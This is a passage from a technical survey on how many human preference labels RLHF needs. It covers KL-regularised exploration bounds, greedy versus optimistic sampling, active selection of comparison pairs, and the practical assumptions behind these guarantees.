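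The extra labels needed for rare responses now enter through D². If two candidate reward functions differ only on a response with reference probability 0.0001, D² is at least 2,500. At λ = 0.1, the first batch needs at least 250,000 labels, even without the other factors. The method does not explore beyond the reference policy, so it has to sample from that policy until rare responses appear.

### What optimism adds under a KL penalty

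Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage condition by restoring the bonus for uncertainty. In each round, their algorithm samples one response and observes its noisy reward. It fits a reward function by least squares, adds the bonus, and reweights the reference policy by exp((fitted reward + bonus)/λ).

With high probability, the total regret over T rounds is at most of order

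(1/λ) · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The usual regret bounds grow as √T.

The difference comes from squaring the uncertainties. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of squared uncertainties to 138 in the earlier example with ten features and 10,000 rounds. A standard analysis adds up the uncertainties themselves, and under the same limit their sum can reach 1,175. This sum grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the sum of squares grows only like log T.

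Optimism also solves the problem of the unknown intermediate policy. With the bonus, the algorithm is unlikely to underestimate any reward. Moving from the true reward to the optimistic one therefore shifts probability towards the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error is highest under the policy that the algorithm runs. The algorithm's own samples measure this error, so the bound needs no factor of exp(1/λ).

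The theorem assumes observed rewards, such as the result of a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues expect known techniques to extend it to comparisons, but they do not prove this. They do extend it to tasks with H steps, where the bound gains a factor of H².

### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the logarithmic rate survives without a bonus, and they prove it for human comparisons. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

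1. For a random prompt, the current policy produces one response and the reference policy produces another.
2. A person marks the better one.
3. A program fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. The next policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(fitted reward/λ).

The algorithm collects pairs as XPO does, but without XPO's extra term. It is greedy, meaning it treats the fitted reward as correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a greedy algorithm can settle on one action and never test the others, but here the penalty keeps the policy random. At λ = 1, even a response with the lowest possible fitted reward keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. At λ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is only 0.005%, although the second response in each pair still comes from the reference policy.

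The proof again bounds the shortfall by the squared error under an unknown policy. That policy and the current one are both within a factor exp(1/λ) of the reference policy, so they are within a factor exp(2/λ) of each other. The average squared error under the unknown policy is therefore at most exp(2/λ) times the average over responses that the algorithm actually samples. The squared uncertainties then add up to about d log T, as they do with optimism.

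Wu and colleagues state their regret bound as exp(1/λ) · d · log(NT/δ), up to constants, but in their appendix they derive the larger factor exp(2/λ) and an additional factor of 1/λ. At λ = 1, exp(1/λ) is 2.7 and exp(2/λ) is 7.4, but at λ = 0.1 they are about 22,000 and 485 million.

An offline version uses no new labels during training. People compare a fixed set of responses, and a program fits the reward once and uses it to reweight the reference policy. If both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, the number of labels needed is again proportional to 1/ε, with the same exponential factor. On this account, a strong penalty can replace both the bonus and online data collection.

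Wu and colleagues also drop the assumption that a reward exists. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent. They instead seek a policy that no rival can beat in a game where the KL penalty applies to both players. This policy is again a reweighted version of the reference policy, but the weights depend on the probability of beating an opponent instead of on a reward. The regret still grows like log T, but the bound in the appendix includes a factor of up to exp(9/λ), which is about 8,100 even at λ = 1.

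### What the simulations test

Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with six fixed responses and rewards that depend linearly on the features of prompts and responses. Over five repetitions with λ = 1, greedy sampling improved at nearly the same rate as versions that added a bonus of either of two sizes, though its regret was slightly higher. Greedy sampling also converged at λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/3.

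These settings are easy for the greedy method. At λ = 1/3, the optimal policy for rewards between 0 and 1 can change a response's probability by at most a factor of 20, and with only six responses, a good one is easy to find. The comparison with optimism used only λ = 1, where a bonus can help little. The simulations confirm the rate where the constant is small, but they don't show how greedy sampling behaves at λ = 0.05, the weight that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries.

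### Is the exponential factor real?

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs the exponential factor. A small example suggests that some of it is unavoidable. In this example, response A has a reward of 0, response B has a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives B with probability exp(−1/(2λ)). The best policy nearly always gives B and has a value of about 1/2.

Before anyone has seen B, the labels are equally consistent with B being better or worse than A. If the maximum-likelihood fit happens to rank B below A, the policy avoids B and loses about 1/2 in every round until the reference policy produces B by chance. This takes about exp(1/(2λ)) rounds, which is 148 at λ = 0.1, about 22,000 at λ = 0.05 and 72 billion at λ = 0.02. Breaking the tie in favour of the untested response would end the wait, but that is optimism, which is a form of exploration.

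This agrees with Xie and colleagues' result that online DPO can stay far from the best value for ½ · exp(1/(8λ)) rounds. The greedy theorem doesn't contradict it, because a bound with a factor of exp(2/λ) allows an exponentially long wait. The log T growth in regret describes what happens once T is large enough. At λ = 0.1, the bound in the appendix is above 50 billion before multiplying by the factors for d and log T. No round can add more than 2 to the regret, so the bound doesn't usefully limit regret in runs with fewer than tens of billions of comparisons.

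The example also shows how loose the bound can be, since 148 rounds is manageable. The actual difficulty depends on how rarely the reference policy produces good responses, while exp(1/λ) only limits how much a rare response can matter to the target.

Real reward models can give scores outside the range from 0 to 1, and a wider range R changes the factor to exp(R/λ). Measured KL divergences better show how far language models move. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the policy trained with HyPO ended with a divergence of 49 from its reference. This is the average logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), so a typical summary had become about 10²¹ times as likely as before. Much of that increase may reflect wording rather than quality, but the policy is still well outside the range where a small exp(1/λ) guarantees coverage.

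### Labels are cheap here, but responses may not be

All these algorithms assume that the program can sample from the reference policy reweighted by exp(r̂(y)/λ), where r̂ is the fitted reward. One way is rejection sampling. The program draws a response y from the reference policy, accepts it with probability exp((r̂(y) − 1)/λ), and otherwise tries again. This takes exp(1/λ)/Z attempts on average.

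In the example of the response with a reference probability of 0.0001, if the fitted reward is accurate, each accepted response takes about 2.7 attempts at λ = 1, 6,900 at λ = 0.1 and 10,000 at λ = 0.05. Rejected responses need no labels, so they don't add to the query complexity, but the model has to generate them and the reward model has to score them. The number of labels can therefore be small, both in total and relative to the number of samples, even though the method requires a lot of computation.

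In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi also find that poor coverage by the base model increases running time, not the amount of data needed. In their analysis, a good base model therefore helps exploration mainly by reducing the computation it requires.

### Longer tasks with random outcomes

So far, a response has counted as a single action. In a task with many steps, the program also has to learn the environment's transitions, and Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, determines how much data this takes. Liu assumes that the rewards are known and that the program can try any action in any state any number of times, so the result doesn't cover learning from human comparisons or reaching unfamiliar states.

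Under these conditions, a greedy method needs about

K H³ / (ε · max(ε, λ))

sampled transitions, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of state-action pairs and H the effective length of the task. No algorithm can do better in general over most of the range of ε, even if it chooses where to sample as it goes. The rate is 1/ε when ε is below λ, and 1/ε² otherwise. With 1,000 state-action pairs, H = 10, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the penalty cuts the count from 100 million to 10 million, ignoring constants.

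Liu also derives the best way to divide samples between state-action pairs. Sampling all pairs equally often can take up to K times as many samples as the best division, for instance when a few noisy transitions affect most of the outcome. Choosing data carefully can therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed, even where it cannot improve the rate at which the error falls. Simulations on small problems showed both regimes, with the error falling as 1/√n at first and as 1/n later.

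In offline learning, the program can't choose its data, so the reference policy's coverage matters again. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies this case with observed rewards instead of comparisons. Suppose each trajectory has a fixed length H and rewards are at most 1 per step. When an action always has the same consequence, as when a language model appends a token, the optimal policy gives no trajectory more than exp(H/λ) times its reference probability. This bound is the single-step limit with the total reward in place of r.

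Random transitions break that limit. After each lucky outcome, the best policy can favour the next promising action more than the reference policy does, and along a lucky path these increases multiply. Liu proves a weaker guarantee. If something happens with probability p under the best policy, its probability under the reference policy is at least

exp(−2.75 H/λ) · p^(1 + 6H/λ).

For p = 0.01, this is 0.00006 when λ = 6H, but only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ when λ = H. The constants may be far from optimal, but an exponent of order H/λ is unavoidable when λ is at least H. When λ is at least 1.4H, a pessimistic algorithm can learn from the reference policy's own data without any further assumption about coverage, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in 1/ε.

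The same paper shows how greedy learning can fail offline. One option succeeds 75% of the time, and the reference policy picks it half the time. The other half is spread over many rare options, each of which succeeds 50% of the time. Many of these rare options are tried only once in the data, and some of those single trials succeed. A greedy algorithm estimates that the options with a successful single trial always succeed, so it puts at least half of its probability on them. In expectation, it loses at least 9% of the discounted reward that success can bring, even though the data cover the best policy well. A pessimistic algorithm avoids this mistake because it lowers its estimates for options with only one trial.

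The failure occurs only when λ is below about 1/35 of the range of values. The exponential factor in a greedy guarantee is then at least exp(35), or about 10¹⁵, so the failure is compatible with Wu and colleagues' offline theorem, though that theorem covers comparisons rather than the observed rewards used here. Online greedy sampling would correct these overestimates more easily, because the policy would try the lucky options again and people would see them fail. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the policy may not sample an underestimated response again for a long time.

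### When a bonus still pays

XPO and greedy sampling pursue the same regularised objective, so their guarantees can be compared directly. The number of labels grows as 1/ε² for XPO, with no exponential factor in 1/λ, and as exp(2/λ)/(λε) for greedy sampling. Ignoring all other factors, the greedy guarantee is better when ε is below λ · exp(−2/λ), which is 0.14 at λ = 1, 0.009 at λ = 0.5 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at λ = 0.1. Both approaches therefore work when the penalty λ is strong, and an exploration bonus mainly changes the constant. Only XPO's guarantee is useful when the penalty is weak, and it requires coverability to be small and, like the greedy theorem, the true reward to be among the candidates.

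SE-POPO has a different goal. Its guarantee concerns the reward itself, and the KL penalty is only a temporary aid, so the penalty's weight shrinks as the run gets longer. Fast rates help little with this goal. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.0001, and all others have a reward of 0.8. A policy that gives the best response half the time falls short by 0.1. The regularised optimum does this when λ is 0.2/log(10,000), or about 0.022, which makes exp(1/λ) equal to 10²⁰. Liu also points out that approximating the unregularised optimum to within ε requires a λ smaller than ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

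Whether the penalty can replace exploration therefore depends on why developers use it. If they trust the reference policy's behaviour and want only modest changes, they want the regularised optimum, and greedy sampling is a reasonable way to reach it. If they use the penalty to guard against errors in the reward model, any good response it suppresses is a loss. In that case, a stronger penalty improves the theorem's guarantee without making the model more useful.

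There is little practical evidence for fast rates. Zhao and colleagues point out that large language models trained with a KL penalty have improved with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than game-playing systems needed. One of their examples, Anthropic's assistant, used 162,000 human comparisons. But these models also started from extensive pretraining, which alone could explain the difference. A direct test would train the same language model with several KL weights, with and without an exploration bonus, and measure how quickly the shortfall shrinks as labels accumulate.

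## How many labels are saved by choosing what to ask?

Bonuses and penalties change what a policy produces, but someone still has to decide which pairs of responses people should judge. A language model can write sixteen responses to a prompt in seconds, which makes 120 possible pairs, and a labeller may have time for only one. Most RLHF systems draw that pair at random. Active learning means using the labels collected so far to choose the next pair.

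Deciding how to generate behaviour is separate from deciding which pairs people should label. PG-RLHF explores widely but has people label every pair it draws, while a system that generates responses in the ordinary way can still leave most pairs unlabelled. Skipping labels reduces the total number of labels as well as the share of pairs that are labelled.

### Which pairs are worth a label?

One prompt in the study by Asghari and colleagues asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. Suppose the model's responses are "positive", "positive sentiment", "neutral" and a string of random letters. Suppose also that four reward models fit all the labels so far equally well. The table shows how they might predict people's choices.

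| Pair | Chance that people prefer "positive", by model | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" and "neutral" | 88%, 12%, 73%, 27% | 50% | 31 points |
| "positive" and "positive sentiment" | 52%, 48%, 52%, 50% | 51% | 2 points |
| "positive" and random letters | 98.2%, 99.3%, 98.9%, 99.8% | 99% | 0.6 points |

A person's choice between "positive" and "neutral" is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and so is their choice between the near-duplicates "positive" and "positive sentiment". But the first choice helps much more in deciding between the four reward models. If the person prefers "positive" to "neutral", the models' probabilities change from 25% each to 44%, 6%, 37% and 13%. If the person prefers "positive" to "positive sentiment", they change only to 26%, 23%, 26% and 25%. A label on the first pair therefore gives about 250 times as much information about the models.

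The models also agree that the random letters are worse. Their estimates of how much worse may differ, but such a lopsided comparison provides little information about the size of the gap.

A good selection rule therefore picks pairs on which plausible reward models disagree. A single reward model isn't enough, because it would predict about 50% for both the "neutral" pair and the near-duplicates.

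### Asking only above a threshold

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, build such a rule into an algorithm for linear MDPs. Each round has five steps:

1. A program fits the reward weights to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It adds random noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the labelled pairs have covered less. It adds similar noise to its estimates of future value.
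3. It computes the best policy for these noisy estimates. The noise makes the algorithm explore, much as in Thompson sampling.
4. It runs this policy and the policy from the previous round once each, which gives a pair of trajectories.
5. It draws many pairs of reward functions from the noise distribution and measures how far they disagree, on average, about the reward difference between the two trajectories. People judge the pair only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

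If both trajectories come from the same policy, they become near-duplicates as the policy becomes more deterministic. Comparing trajectories from successive policies avoids this problem.

Let x be the difference between the summed features of the two trajectories, and let Σ be the sum of xxᵀ over all labelled pairs, plus a regularising matrix. For normally distributed noise of scale σ, the average disagreement in step 5 works out at

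1.13 · σ · √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

This has the same form as DEPO's bonus, but here it determines whether a pair gets a label. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often x can be unfamiliar, so it also limits the number of labels.

Wu and Sun prove that the number of labels is at most of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε², where κ is again 1/γ and B limits the size of the reward weights. Applying the lemma directly seems to give a smaller bound, d²(κ + B²)/ε², because σ² is of order d(κ + B²). With ten features, κ + B² = 6 and ε = 0.1, that would be 60,000 labels instead of 36 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu and Sun acknowledge that their bound's dependence on d may be loose.

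The regret is of order εT when ε is not too small. The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds, ignoring all factors except ε and T.

| Threshold ε | Labels | Share of rounds with a label | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

The average loss per round is about ε, so the number of labels still grows as 1/ε², but it doesn't depend on T. Once the labels are accurate enough for the chosen threshold, the algorithm can run for another million rounds with hardly any new ones.

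No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in T for every problem. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues showing that any algorithm with regret of order T^(1−β) needs at least on the order of T^(2β) labels on some problems. For the best possible regret, √T, the number of labels must grow in proportion to T.

### When the best response is clearly best

The trade-off disappears if no response is nearly as good as the best one. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, assume that for every prompt, each response is either one of the best or worse by at least a gap Δ. Their algorithm, APPO, uses a linear reward and treats each response as a single action. In each round it draws a baseline response at random and finds the response with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the baseline. If √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) for this pair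 is at most a threshold Γ, the algorithm gives that response without asking anyone. Otherwise it samples a response from its current policy, has a person compare it with the baseline, and updates the policy.

Suppose the threshold Γ is 0.1 and the regularising matrix is the identity. If the features of two responses differ by a vector of length 1, the algorithm stops asking about that direction after 99 labels. If they differ by a vector of length 0.1, it never asks, because the pair is at the threshold before any labels are collected.

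Ji, He and Gu choose Γ so that, in an unlabelled round, the optimistic estimate for the chosen response exceeds its true value by less than Δ. The chosen response has the highest optimistic estimate, and the best response's estimate is at least as high as its own true value, so the chosen response is less than Δ below the best. By the definition of the gap, it must then be one of the best, so rounds without a label add no regret. They show that the total regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of labels of order d²/Δ², however long the algorithm runs. The stated bound leaves out the minimum slope γ of the link function, but in the proof the number of labels also grows as 1/γ².

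With ten features, d²/Δ² is 10,000 for a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million for a gap of 0.01. For free text the gap is probably close to zero, since removing a comma from the best response will often make it only slightly worse. Δ must also be known in advance to set the algorithm's threshold.

### Half the labels for a language model

Ji, He and Gu tested a different rule on a language model. Their practical method, ADPO, is DPO with a threshold on the reward difference implied by the policy. When the difference is below 1.5, so that the predicted preference lies between 18% and 82%, the method uses the label from the dataset. When the difference is larger, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the description and the results show which way it goes.)

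This rule relies on a single model, so it would select the near-duplicates in the example for labeling. Ji, He and Gu say their theory doesn't cover this rule.

The paper's experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 62,000 pairs of responses and measured its average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper describes the labels as human preferences, but the data appear to be UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the responses.

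| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

ADPO beat DPO with about half the labels, but much of the saving did not require choosing pairs. Stopping ordinary DPO at 35,700 labels lowered its score by only 0.06 points. ADPO also trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own confident predictions. Without them, training only on the selected pairs did slightly worse than DPO stopped early, despite using more labels. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than from better choices of which pairs to label.

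The advantage is also uneven. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 1.2 to 1.3 points lower on mathematics problems and on a broad test of knowledge. Without TruthfulQA, its average would be 0.3 points below DPO's. With a stricter threshold and 16,000 labels, its score on the mathematics problems fell to 20.4, from the starting model's 27.9. The labels were meant to train the model to give responses people prefer, but none of these tests measures that.

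### Choosing a whole batch

The rules so far decide on one pair at a time, so labellers have to wait for the algorithm and the algorithm for them. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect many pairs first and then choose among them:

1. The algorithm draws random reward weights from a distribution around the latest fit and trains a policy on them with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method.
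2. It runs this policy and the best policy for the latest fit, and stores the two trajectories without a label.
3. It repeats these steps until the stored pairs would increase the determinant of Σ by a factor of 1 + C, if people labelled them all.
4. It selects pairs from the batch one after another, each time taking the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have produced.
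5. People label the selected pairs, all at the same time if there are enough labellers, and a program fits the reward again.

Statisticians call the fourth step D-optimal design. The determinant is a natural target because the volume of the region of plausible reward weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant.

Suppose there are two features, Σ starts as the identity, and the batch contains ten pairs. In nine of them the trajectories differ by (1, 0), and in the tenth they differ by (0, 1). Labelling each pair once takes ten labels and gives a determinant of 10 × 2 = 20. The greedy selection reaches the same determinant, 5 × 4 = 20, with seven labels, four in the common direction and three in the rare one.

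The saving in this example depends on asking about the rare pair three times. If each pair could have only one label, leaving out any pair would lower the determinant, and the algorithm would never stop early. The calculation treats repeated answers as independent, so it has the same problem as the interface by Wang and colleagues. Labelling similar pairs from different trajectories would avoid the repetition, but the batch must contain such pairs.

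Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the regret over T rounds is of order √((1 + C)κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, and that the number of batches grows only as d log T. With ten features, C = 1 and trajectory features of length at most 1, 10,000 rounds need about 100 batches. The theorem shows that waiting for whole batches and choosing among them increases the regret only a little. It doesn't guarantee fewer labels, because the lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues applies here too.

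For a simpler version of the newer method that labels every pair, about κd³/ε² labels are provably enough to find an ε-optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues' reward-agnostic method has a bound of κ²d²/ε². With ten features (d = 10) and total rewards that vary by up to 5, κd³ is about 150,000 and κ²d² is about 2.3 million. If total rewards vary by at most 1, Zhan and colleagues' bound is the smaller one, because κd³ is about 5,100 and κ²d² about 2,600. The newer method also avoids a computationally impractical search over all pairs of policies by training on random rewards instead.

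In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithms performed nearly as well with at most 150 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with about 4.9 million uses of the true reward. The version with D-optimal design needed the fewest comparisons. The comparisons came from the task's built-in reward function, and balancing a pole is one of the easiest tasks in robotics, so the result is weak evidence of how many labels the algorithms would save on a harder task.

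### The most informative pair may not be the most useful

Reward models can disagree strongly about comparisons that don't matter to the policy. For example, they may disagree about which of two poor responses is worse, while all of them rank a third response above both. A label on the poor pair would be informative, but it wouldn't change what the policy should do.

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, divides the square of each choice's expected loss by the expected information it gives about the best action, and takes the choice with the lowest ratio. A choice with an expected loss of 0.1 that yields 0.01 bits has a ratio of 1. One with an expected loss of 0.3 that yields 0.3 bits has a ratio of 0.3, so the method selects it despite the larger loss. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to RLHF. Asghari and colleagues group the resulting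 method with XPO because both use a bonus to steer the policy towards responses with uncertain rewards.

These quantities require a probability distribution over reward functions. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) points out that computing this distribution, or sampling from it exactly, is infeasible for nearly all reward models based on large language models. Experiments therefore approximate the distribution with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models.

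Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested how much the selection rule matters. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and a rule picked two of them for comparison. The language model itself never changed. The researchers trained only a reward model, and measured success by letting it pick the best of 100 new responses to each test prompt. They compared four rules:

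- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted rewards.
- Infomax takes the pair on which an ensemble's predicted preferences vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two members of the ensemble at random and takes the favourite response of each.

Averaging over five runs, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They attribute this to infomax continuing to collect information about responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling queries only responses that at least one member of the ensemble ranks highest. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000 queries.

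Every rule chose from candidates written by the same fixed language model, so this tenfold saving comes from selecting pairs and using the ensemble. Its size may be affected by the limit on training data, since each learner kept only its latest 3,200 comparisons and a passive learner that kept all 30,000 might have done better. It may also be affected by the use of simulated labels, which came from a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro that chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

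For one prompt, the simulator preferred the better of two responses only 57.5% of the time. Both double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration predicted the wrong preference at some point during training. The ensemble's uncertainty range still included the right answer, so double Thompson sampling kept collecting evidence and corrected its prediction. Boltzmann exploration had no measure of uncertainty and was still wrong after 40,000 queries.

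### The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Several of the same researchers, including Asghari, extended this work to a system that also trains the language model. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and trained it using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, programming and mathematics. Each prompt produced one comparison. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

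Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of using these comparisons:

| Variant | Where the responses come from | Which pair gets a label | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random responses | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy, 16 responses per prompt | Two random responses out of the 16 | After every 64 labels |
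| Information-directed | Current policy, 16 responses per prompt | The pair with the most disagreement | After every 64 labels |

In the information-directed variant, an ensemble of 100 small networks sits on top of the reward model and adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member combines a network with fixed random weights and a network that learns from the labels. The fixed weights differ between members, so the members' predictions differ until there are enough labels to correct them. The program computes the 100 predicted preferences for each of the 120 possible pairs, then selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

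This is the infomax rule of the earlier study. Despite the variant's name, the rule doesn't divide by a measure of regret, unlike information-directed sampling. Infomax may work better here because the responses come from an improving policy, so fewer of them are known to be poor. The later study doesn't compare infomax with double Thompson sampling.

The information-directed variant needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate over the starting model that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. It generated 32 responses per label (16 responses to each of 128 prompts for every 64 labels), or about 640,000 responses by 20,000 labels.

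### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs?

The tenfold figure compares two complete systems, which differ in at least four ways:

1. The online policy changes after every batch, so the labels concern responses that the current policy would give.
2. Both online variants train the policy on the best and the worst of 16 responses, according to the reward model. The offline variant trains on random pairs.
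3. Both online variants add a small positive number, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.
4. Only the information-directed variant chooses pairs with the ensemble.

Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping earlier or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. If one response has a 70% chance of winning, its signal is 0.2 and the other's is −0.2. Adding a nudge of 0.05 changes these to 0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the probability of good responses more than it lowers that of bad ones.

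The comparison between the online and information-directed variants comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing pairs. The information-directed variant's reward model also has a more complex final part, but that change did not help the other variants. Asghari and colleagues show the difference between the online and information-directed variants only as curves on a graph, and they describe the gains from online learning and from uncertainty-based exploration as enormous without giving a number for either. The text therefore supports a tenfold saving for the whole system, but not for choosing pairs alone. The periodic variant can't help divide the saving at 20,000 labels between its causes, because it is identical to the offline variant until its first policy change, after 25,600 labels.

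They also tried online training without a separate reward model, as in DPO. Their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was still much worse than online RLHF with a reward model. This indirectly supports the idea that a reward is easier to learn than a policy, although other differences between the methods could also explain the gap.

Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier studies of active exploration at two- to fivefold, with a narrower range of prompts.

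### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The projection that a million labels would achieve as much as a billion do offline comes from fitting the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w of each method at n labels, where a and b are constants to be fitted. For offline RLHF, it extends the curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data.

Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold one at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. In the 2024 study, all the curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models. A similar limit would make the projection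 too high or too low, depending on which method levelled off first.

The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because the prompts come from an internal collection and the paper doesn't give the size of the nudge or the learning rates. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to provide enough detail for reproduction. They also developed all four variants by trial and error, so the result depends partly on how well they tuned each one.

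Another limitation is that the rater is simulated. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and it both labels the training pairs and judges the final responses, so a policy that learned to exploit its peculiarities would be rewarded for it. Because the rater is much larger than the trained model, its preferences are more complex than that model can easily represent, which makes the test harder. But the simulation still leaves out the errors human raters make when they get tired, misread a response or fail to notice a difference.

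### Savings from earlier tasks

Labels from related tasks can also reduce the number that a new task needs, because tasks often share structure. Data on opening windows and drawers, for example, could help a program learn a reward for opening doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons from ten simulated robot tasks. They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. After each round of new comparisons, they reset the reward model to these starting weights and adapted it again using all the comparisons for the new task.

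On six new tasks, this method generally matched the results of PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm, with a twentieth of the comparisons. PEBBLE had used 25,000 to learn to open a drawer, so this method would use 1,250 for such a task. With the smaller number, PEBBLE failed to learn a useful policy. The method's count excludes the comparisons for the ten earlier tasks, which came from known reward functions, so the saving is largest for a developer who already has such data. The labels for the new tasks were also simulated, although Hejna and Sadigh later trained robot policies with real people's feedback.

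Hejna and Sadigh's algorithm selects pairs by the disagreement of an ensemble, much as infomax does, but they don't expect this to be the main source of savings. They cite earlier work in which active selection was not significantly more data-efficient than random sampling in practice. Christiano and colleagues also found that their attempt to pick informative pairs worsened performance on some tasks.

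One possible reason is that the ensemble of reward models receives a robot's exact positions and movements, while a person watches a short video. Two clips can differ in a detail that makes the ensemble's predictions disagree but that nobody can see in the video. The person then has to guess, and the program uses the guess as evidence about the reward. Selecting for disagreement could make such pairs more common than in a random sample.

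Informative pairs can also take longer to judge. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a question about the main reason for a 1933 US order against hoarding gold. The least informative pair is two almost identical sentences, while the most informative is two longer explanations that reach the same conclusion with different supporting arguments. A person would have to read both explanations and perhaps check them against the article. A simulated rater takes the same time for either pair, so a tenfold reduction in simulated labels could mean a smaller reduction in hours of human work.

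## Which assumptions must hold in practice?

A theorem showing that few labels are enough applies only if its assumptions are true, and real raters, reward models and training runs violate most of those assumptions to some degree.

| Assumption | Guarantees that use it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward, or the best policy, is among the candidates (realisability) | Wang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | Some error remains however many labels people give |
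| Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one reward for all raters | Zhu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, Du and colleagues | The fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared, and may describe nobody |
| Labels are independent | Nearly all, but especially the methods that repeat a question (Wang and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | Repeated answers add less information than the proof counts |
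| The labelled data cover the policy that training produces | Zhu and colleagues, Song and colleagues | Training exploits errors on untested behaviour |
| Comparisons with the baseline policy reveal the value of its own features | Du and colleagues | Shared features cancel, and nobody learns their reward |
| The program finds exact optima | Zhan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues | The theorem doesn't apply to the network that developers train |

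### When no candidate reward is right

Suppose people like answers of medium length. Short, medium and long responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only give a score that changes linearly with length. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is a flat score, because the evidence for longer and shorter answers cancels out. Even a million labels would not fix this. If people mostly compare short with medium responses, the score rises with length. This is worse than a flat score because the policy then favours long responses, which are as bad as short ones.

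This is misspecification, meaning that even the best candidate reward is wrong. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze its effect under a KL penalty in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. They define ζ as the best candidate's largest error over all prompts and responses. In the length example, ζ is 0.5 because a flat score of 0.5 is off by 0.5 everywhere, and no sloping score has a smaller maximum error.

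Their algorithm is the optimistic one by Zhao and colleagues with one change. It adds ζ to the exploration bonus, so that the estimate stays above the true reward even though no candidate matches it. With high probability the regret over T rounds is at most of order

(1/λ) · [d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²],

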